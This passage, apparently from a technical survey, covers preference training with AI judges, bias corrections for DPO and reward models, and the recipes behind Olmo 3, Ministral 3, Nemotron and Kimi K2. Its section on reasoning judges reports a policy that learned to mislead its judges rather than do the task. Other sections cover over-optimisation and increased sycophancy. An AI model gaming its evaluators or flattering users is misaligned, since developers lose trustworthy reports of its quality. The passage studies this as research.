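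Zhang and colleagues attribute this to continued exploration by online methods, but the KL penalty could explain much of it. Online DPO updated its reference policy each round, so it applied the same reward several times, as REBEL does. With b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, three rounds raise the factor from 148 to about 3 million. PPO's KL penalty started at 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Both differences would increase formatting even if fresh responses had no effect of their own.

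### Training against judges that reason

A policy can also find weaknesses that nobody put in the data. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as a stand-in for true preferences. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its 0-to-9 scores, then used those judges to train three policies with GRPO. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in text first.

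Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score from the judge that trained them. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

The trained model's scores kept rising with judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters that had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly.

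The judges' accuracy before training did not predict these results. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed responses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' later scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gpt-oss-120b's grading criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
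| 4B, reasoning, first trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, first trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

The judge with the highest agreement on fixed test pairs did not prevent over-optimisation, and two judges with almost identical agreement produced opposite results. Such pairs contain few of the unusual responses that a policy learns to produce during training. Judges that wrote an average of 43 or 200 tokens of reasoning before scoring also produced weaker policies, on average, than one that wrote 982.

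But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to raise its scores by misleading the judge instead of doing what the user asked. All of the roughly 100 responses they inspected did this. The strategy also worked on gpt-oss-120b, even after they rewrote that model's instructions to guard against it. The small judge had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b and may have learned its weaknesses too, which would help explain why the same strategy deceived both.

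The strategy also worked on a different judge, one that compared responses. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to those of the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. A developer who checked the policy only with a second AI judge would have concluded that it was excellent.

Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 8-billion-parameter judges that compared pairs of responses, and rewarded each response for its share of wins within its group. The reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of test pairs, and the non-reasoning judge on 90.0%. As before, training with the non-reasoning judge led to over-optimisation, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge scored well by misleading its judges. That policy reached 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts.

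Switching from scores to comparisons therefore did not remove the weakness, and it made training about six times slower on the same hardware. It may also have created a new weakness, since some of the policy's text could lower the judge's assessment of the competing response. The pairwise experiments used only one policy model and one size of judge, so they do not establish which format is harder to exploit.

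### Where a developer can find the bias

A developer cannot identify b from the comparisons alone, because a bonus for a feature and a real difference in quality have the same effect on the labels. The developer needs other evidence, such as trusted human labels or pairs edited to differ only in the feature. Where this evidence can be used differs among the three training procedures.

| | Two-stage RLHF | DPO on stored pairs | Online training with a pairwise judge |
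|---|---|---|---|
| Where the bias is before policy training | The labels and the reward model's scores | The labels | The judge |
| How to look for it | Score edited pairs | Compare a sample of labels with people's | Show the judge edited pairs in both orders |
| How to correct it | Adjust the scores or refit the reward model | Relabel the pairs or correct the loss | Change the judge's instructions, ask in both orders, or adjust the reward |
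| What can still go wrong | The policy finds responses the audit did not cover | The policy learns a bias that the sample missed | The judge is misled by new kinds of response |

A developer can test a fixed reward model before any policy has learned from it. The developer can test DPO's implicit reward in the same way, but only after the policy has been trained, so correcting it means training again. An online judge needs checking throughout training, for example with monitoring like GPRL's.

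A developer who knows b, which is hard to measure, can easily correct for the bias in either approach. With a reward model, they subtract b × f from the score. With DPO, they add b × (f(y_w) − f(y_l)) to the implicit-reward gap inside the loss. That term accounts for the judge's bias, so the policy has to fit only the rest of the judge's preferences.

### Auditing a reward signal

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a bias that reached released models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that a "Nerdy" personality option accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

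OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit also spread to outputs generated without the Nerdy instructions, where this reward did not apply. As mentions increased with the instructions, they increased by almost the same proportion without them.

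OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and its demonstration data contained many examples of the habit, so the company told the model in its instructions to avoid such words. Correcting a reward does not remove a habit from models that have already learned it, or from data those models wrote.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for biases that nobody has identified yet, whereas that audit began with a word users had noticed. It proposes explanations for a reward model's preferences and tests them by editing the responses. It found six features that could raise a score without improving the answer, using 50 pairs scored by one reward model. The researchers then used such features to build new training data for three reward models, all of which became more robust on two tests of bias and largely kept their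 general accuracy.

An audit can also examine the people who supply the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for changes in raters' state that affect their preferences. A Bradley-Terry reward model would learn the resulting bias like any other.

### Correcting the scores

Deleting the affected data is the most obvious correction, but it can make the reward model less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair that contained bold text or a list, they removed 57% of the data. The reward model no longer favoured either format, but its accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

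Training a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, worked better. The sum of the two is trained to fit the labels, while an added loss discourages the quality score from correlating with the amount of formatting. The first version lost accuracy on bold text, which was too rare for a stable estimate of the correlation. Skipping the added loss when a batch contained no formatting solved this. The reward model then preferred bold text 50.5% of the time, down from 89.0%, and lists 53.0% of the time, down from 92.5%. Its accuracy on the harder chat questions was 72.8%.

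*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares corrections that don't require retraining the reward model. One subtracts one point from the score for every 1,000 characters. Another estimates how the score depends on length and subtracts the part that does. The paper's own method finds the neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraphs, bold text and two other features, and fixes each at its typical value, changing fewer than 2% of the neurons.

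They used the corrected scores to label pairs for DPO. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 with a 2-billion-parameter reward model:

| Correction to the reward model | Length-adjusted win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 26.1% | 32.1% | 1,968 |
| None | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| Fixed length penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 |
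| Estimated length effect | 39.8% | 47.6% | 2,119 |
| Fixed neurons | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 |

The fixed penalty gave the best length-adjusted result, but it made responses shorter than before training, and the ordinary win rate fell by 7 points. A penalty that is too large creates the opposite bias, which training also amplifies. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points per 1,000 characters and the developer subtracts 1 point for the same length. With β = 0.1, the remaining −0.6 reduces the probability of a response, relative to that of an equally good one 1,000 characters shorter, by a factor of about 400.

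Correcting for an estimated effect of length can also go too far. When Shinoda and colleagues applied that correction to a larger reward model and tested it on RM-Bench, the model went from favouring elaborate style to favouring plain style. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 80% when the better response was plainer in style, but fell from 88% to 60% when the better response was more elaborate.

Fixing the neurons avoided these losses, but its gains were less consistent. With the larger reward model, it raised the length-adjusted win rate by only 1.7 points, compared with 6.3 for the length penalty. It also left the length of the trained model's answers almost unchanged in both cases.

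Shapira and colleagues calculate a penalty for agreement that, in theory, avoids overshooting. It equals β times the logarithm of the ratio in their formula, or zero if the logarithm is negative. When the bias is the same for every response and quality is otherwise equal, the penalty is b. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy, the penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary RLHF policy. But it needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training.

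A penalty can also correct the reward from an online judge. Beam's developers subtracted a length penalty because their judge favoured long answers. An earlier version of their training had peaked and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge, while the final version kept improving. They also made other changes between versions, so the penalty's share of the improvement is unknown. Their automated ratings predicted a 56.5% win rate over a competing model, and the win rate among human raters was 56.3%.

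### Debiased DPO

A developer may not know which features the judge favours. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct the DPO loss without naming any. They use many pairs with AI labels and a small set with both human and AI labels:

corrected loss = L(AI labels, large set) − [ L(AI labels, small set) − L(human labels, small set) ]

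L is the average DPO loss. The bracketed term measures how much the AI labels distort the loss, and subtracting it removes that distortion from the loss on the large set.

Suppose pairs differ only in a feature that people don't care about, so people choose the response with the feature 50% of the time, but the AI judge chooses it 62% of the time. If the small set shows the same percentages, the correction gives 62 − (62 − 50) = 50%. The corrected loss is then lowest when the policy's implicit reward doesn't depend on the feature.

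If the human-labelled responses came from a different model than the one that produced the large set, each human-labelled pair also needs a weight. The weight is the probability that the large set's model would produce the two responses, divided by the probability that the human-labelled set's model would.

The small set has to measure only the judge's errors, so it can be much smaller than a full set of human labels. In Xia and colleagues' bound, its contribution to the policy's error is proportional to

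√( disagreement rate / number of human labels )

In this term, 1,000 human labels count as about 20,000 if people and the judge disagree on 5% of pairs, but as 2,500 if they disagree on 40%.

The guarantee assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy can express the human reward, and that the reference policy gives every response at least some minimum probability. The bound grows as that minimum shrinks. A response of several hundred tokens can have an extremely small probability, so the bound gives little idea of the error for a real language model.

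The subtraction could also let a large model lower the corrected loss without limit by memorising the small set. When the two labels on a pair disagree, the corrected loss falls at a constant rate as the implicit-reward gap widens in favour of the human choice, whereas ordinary DPO's updates shrink as the gap widens. A developer would therefore need to stop training early or limit the gaps in some other way.

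*DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators, combining a small amount of human feedback with many cheaper AI labels.

### Debiased IPO

Xia and colleagues' second method does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption. It trains the policy for its win rate against the reference policy, as IPO does, but with fresh responses. The AI judge estimates the win rate, and the human-labelled pairs provide the correction:

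corrected win rate = judge's estimate − weighted average of ( AI label − human label )

A label is 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. If the judge estimates a win rate of 70% and the weighted average error is 8 points, the corrected figure is 62%. The weights favour pairs whose first response is likely under the current policy and whose second is likely under the reference policy, so the correction changes as the policy does. (The method also counts each pair with the two responses swapped.)

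As with Ackermann and colleagues' reweighting, a few pairs can receive very large weights once the policy moves away from the stored responses. The algorithm limits the weights to keep training stable, but the limited weights no longer fully correct the error. The theory avoids this problem by assuming the ratios stay within fixed bounds.

Its main advantage is that the lasting error depends on the judge's error multiplied by the error in the estimated response probabilities. If each is 10%, the product is only 1%. Xia and colleagues also prove that the method eventually estimates win rates more accurately than human labels alone. Their proof requires the judge's preferences to approach people's as the data grows, so it doesn't cover a judge with a fixed bias.

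### How well the corrections worked

In most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the correct labels at random, then restored the correct labels for 20% of pairs. They also ran tests in which a less accurate AI judge supplied the labels and a more accurate one took the place of people. The table gives win rates against reference responses when the models mostly choose their most probable tokens.

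| Method and task | Source of wrong labels | Uncorrected | Corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summaries | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| DPO, dialogue | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| DPO, dialogue | Less accurate judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| Online IPO, summaries | Random flips | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| Online IPO, summaries | Less accurate judge | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

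Randomly flipping labels is a poor test of bias because it favours no particular feature. Flipping 40% of labels turns a 100% preference into 60% and a 0% preference into 40%, which shrinks the gaps between scores. Debiased DPO recovered about 90% of the lost performance in tests with random flips, but only 60% when a real judge made the mistakes. The two judges in the second test agreed on just 62% of pairs, so the task was also difficult.

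Debiased IPO recovered less than a third of the loss in both tests on summaries. Ordinary, uncorrected IPO on stored pairs reached 73.1% in the test with random flips, slightly more than the debiased online version, and 76.7% in the test with the less accurate judge, slightly less than the debiased version. When the models chose their tokens more randomly in the test with the less accurate judge, ordinary IPO reached 74.6% and debiased IPO 67.8%. A variant of debiased IPO that gives the human labels extra weight did better, reaching 82.4% and 73.1% in the two settings.

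These experiments show that correcting the AI labels is better than treating them as human labels. But none of them trained a policy on the human-labelled pairs alone, so they don't show whether adding corrected AI labels is better than leaving them out.

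## What published training recipes use

Most of the experiments so far vary one part of training at a time. Developers releasing a model have to choose all the parts together, and they describe some of those choices in technical reports. The companies with the strongest models disclose little about preference training, so the detailed accounts come mainly from developers who publish their models' weights.

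Four accounts are especially useful. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) covers small models from the French company Mistral. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes fully open models from the research institute Ai2, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a small reasoning model from Nvidia, and the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

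| Model | Training after demonstrations | What decides which response is better | How the verdict trains the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 Instruct | Online DPO | A trained pairwise judge | DPO loss on fresh pairs |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | A trained pairwise judge | DPO loss on fresh pairs |
| Olmo 3 Think | DPO, then reinforcement learning | Which of two models wrote it | DPO loss on stored pairs |
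| Olmo 3 Instruct | DPO, then reinforcement learning | Which of two models wrote it, or a GPT judge | DPO loss on stored pairs |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, on preferences, then on checkable tasks again | A trained pairwise judge | Reward for fresh responses |
| Kimi K2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and preferences together | The model itself | Reward for fresh responses |

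None of these recipes uses a Bradley-Terry reward model to score the policy's responses, although Mistral and Ai2 use DPO, whose loss has the Bradley-Terry form.

### DPO before reinforcement learning

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly.

In Think's 200,000 pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. No person or judge compared the responses. This method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either of them is.

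Ai2 gives two reasons for the choice. Few open reasoning models existed, so it could not easily collect the varied responses that an AI judge needs. The policy had also stopped improving by imitating Qwen3 32B. When Ai2 trained a 7-billion-parameter development model to imitate the preferred responses, its average on ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same kind of responses, each paired with a weak one, raised the average to 72.9.

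Ai2 then tested whether reinforcement learning makes the DPO stage unnecessary:

| Training after demonstrations, 7 billion parameters | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Each figure comes from one evaluation run, and the last model also had the most training in total. The model without DPO caught up, or nearly did, on some tasks that reinforcement learning targeted directly. DPO's advantage lasted mainly on tasks that reinforcement learning did not improve.

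Longer reinforcement learning can also erase gains from DPO. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter Think model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 69.1% to 78.6%, but the rate fell to 74.2% after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and to 69.1% after 2,300. Over the same period, the model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 34.4% to 68.1%. The reinforcement learning included chat prompts, but a Qwen3 32B judge scored the responses to them one at a time, from 0 to 1.

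### What makes a stored pair useful

For Instruct, Ai2 combined about 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen models with 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 longer conversations. In its first attempt at the judged pairs, Ai2 upgraded both the judge and the models that wrote the responses, but the new pairs worked no better than those for its previous model, OLMo 2. Ai2 suspected that the responses in each pair differed little in quality because nearly all of them were now good, so it made the rejected responses worse.

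| Preference data for DPO, 7 billion parameters | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 |
| Pairs from the upgraded judge and writers | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always among the writers | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Qwen pairs and the improved judged pairs | 60.4 |

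Ai2 concludes that the two sources complement each other, but one benchmark, BigBench-Hard, accounts for about 70% of the combination's lead over the Qwen pairs alone. Without it, the lead shrinks from 2.8 points to about 1.

Results on AlpacaEval and logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while results on competition mathematics kept improving for longer, so Ai2 tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* likewise reports that training on a subset of its 264,806 pairs typically worked slightly better than training on all of them. Both results fit the over-optimisation that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in DPO.

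The pairs also had a length bias. In about a fifth of them, the preferred response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ai2 limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data, which lowered mathematics scores after DPO but gave a better model after reinforcement learning. Ai2 suggests that a more concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per response during reinforcement learning.

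Limiting length does not remove other differences between a strong model and a weak one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. DPO on only the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophantic agreement than DPO on only the Qwen pairs.

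Pukdee and colleagues' theory helps explain this. A score fitted to the Qwen pairs measures how much a response resembles the strong model's writing, so any trait more common in that writing raises the score, whether or not people want it.

Training on the same data can also fail for reasons unrelated to the data or to DPO. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on Think's pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. At first, DPO made the model less accurate, although the same recipe caused no such problem in an ordinary model. After the developers switched off the two mechanisms that balance the load between the parts, DPO improved helpfulness while preserving reasoning.

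### Online DPO as the last stage

Mistral uses preference training after reinforcement learning because its reasoning models had become good at hard problems but were weaker in conversation. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a pairwise judge estimates the probability that each one is better. For the reasoning models, Mistral removes the reasoning before the judge compares the answers.

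Standard DPO treats one response as the certain winner. Mistral instead weights both possible outcomes by the judge's probabilities. Leaving out its rescaling of β, the loss has this form:

loss = −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d)

Here p is the judge's probability that the first response is better, and d is that response's implicit reward minus the other's. Unless p is exactly 0 or 1, the best value of d is finite, which avoids the unlimited reward gaps that Azar and colleagues warned about. This depends on the judge's confidence being reasonable, since wrongly reporting 99% instead of 80% raises the best value of d from 1.39 to 4.6. Mistral therefore also calibrates the judge's probabilities.

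Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues report that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either demonstrations alone or offline DPO, but they give no figures for this comparison. A practical reason they give for using fresh responses is that models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, and a response that does so during training automatically loses its comparison. Stored responses from other models would rarely contain the loops that the policy falls into.

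Online DPO substantially improved the 8- and 14-billion-parameter reasoning models on chat benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model gained little on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations, so Mistral released the version trained with online DPO.

Mistral's order of stages would avoid Olmo 3's loss of chat quality during reinforcement learning. Ai2's order, with DPO first, gave Olmo 3 a better starting point for reinforcement learning. A developer could also combine the two orders by adding a stage.

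### A pairwise judge as the reward

Nvidia uses a judge model's comparisons as a reward in GRPO. The judge is a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that Nvidia trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences and synthetic safety data. It reads two responses, reasons about them, scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and then rates the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). During the judge's training, its reward fell in proportion to how far its scores and rating were from the correct ones.

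The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt. Nvidia arranges them in a circle and compares each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16 calls and avoids comparing all 120 pairs. Each response appears first in one comparison and second in the other.

A response's reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores rather than its share of wins. The rating of the pair affects the reward only when the judge gives both responses the same score, but the effect can be large. If both responses score 4 and the judge rates the pair 2, the adjusted scores are 5.5 and 2.5. If they score 4 and 3 with the same rating, they stay one point apart. So in most cases the policy trains on a separate score for each response, even though the judge compares them in pairs.

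Early in this training, responses grew longer, mostly in the reasoning, which is not included in the judge's input. Nvidia added a length adjustment within each group, worth up to half a point for shorter reasoning and up to half a point for a shorter answer. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer each received another half point if the response also scored in roughly the top fifth of its group. Nvidia reports that verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy.

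Nvidia chose a judge that reasons because, according to other studies it cites, such judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce reward hacking. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that this depends on model size. At 7 or 8 billion parameters, models that output only a score did better than judges that reason, but they gained little from growing to 70 billion. Judges that reason improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Nvidia's judge is far larger than that, so its choice is consistent with the trend.

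*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from Nvidia, uses the same underlying judge and length adjustment but compares every pair of responses to get a higher-quality signal. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online retailer Shopee, uses an 8-billion-parameter judge to compare each response with a reference answer, where one exists. The reward is 1 if the response is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse. This takes only one comparison per response, but once every response in a group beats the reference, the rewards no longer distinguish between them.

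### A model that judges itself

During the demonstration stage, Moonshot uses open and in-house preference data to train Kimi K2 to judge responses. During reinforcement learning, the model ranks its own responses by comparing them in pairs, using written criteria such as clarity and rules against opening with praise or against explaining why an answer is good. Moonshot does this to extend reinforcement learning to tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

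Moonshot keeps training the judge on fresh responses to tasks with checkable answers, because a fixed judge could fall behind the policy. It expects the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks.

The policy's loss on each response resembles SPPO's:

loss = ( r − r̄ − τ × log( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) )²

Here r is the response's reward, r̄ is the average reward in its group, π_old is the policy that generated the responses, and τ limits how far the policy moves. If r were the response's share of wins against the rest of the group, r̄ would be 1/2, and this loss would equal SPPO's multiplied by a constant.

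Moonshot acknowledges that its criteria, which penalise hedging and reward a single clear recommendation, may favour confident answers. A confident tone can already sway pairwise judges, so the criteria could strengthen that bias.

K2 won 85.0% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, as judged by an AI. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, a policy that had learned to mislead its judge did even better on that kind of test, so K2's fifth place on a public leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 blind votes by users, is better evidence of quality. Both results reflect all of K2's training, so neither isolates the effect of self-judging. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes Moonshot's successor to K2.

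### Why the recipes differ

These ablations mostly test the data and training stages. They do not compare a Bradley-Terry reward model, DPO and a pairwise judge on the same preferences, so a developer's choice of method shows that it can work at scale but not that it outperformed the alternatives.

Compute and infrastructure also influence the choice. DPO on stored pairs doesn't require the model to generate responses during training, while reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model needed 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to train on them. Ai2's first reinforcement learning run for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days, and better software later cut this to 6.

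The choice of method also depends on whether a developer already trains on checkable tasks, which make up about 80% of the prompts in Think's reinforcement learning. A developer who has built a system to generate and reward fresh responses for mathematics and code can add a pairwise judge as another source of reward. Other developers would have to build that system first. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO on AI-made preferences because it is simple and works well.

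Lambert also lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. Nvidia has since adopted a pairwise judge for Nemotron 3 Nano, while Ai2 kept DPO and changed the data. Work around Tülu 3, in 2024, suggested that some of the paired responses should come from the model being trained. Think's pairs include no such responses, which seems to conflict with the evidence for using them. Think does train on them later, during reinforcement learning.

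For SmolLM3, another open model, the developers independently chose the same two Qwen models to write their pairs. Few open models could write the reasoning that both teams needed, which weakens their agreement as evidence for that choice.
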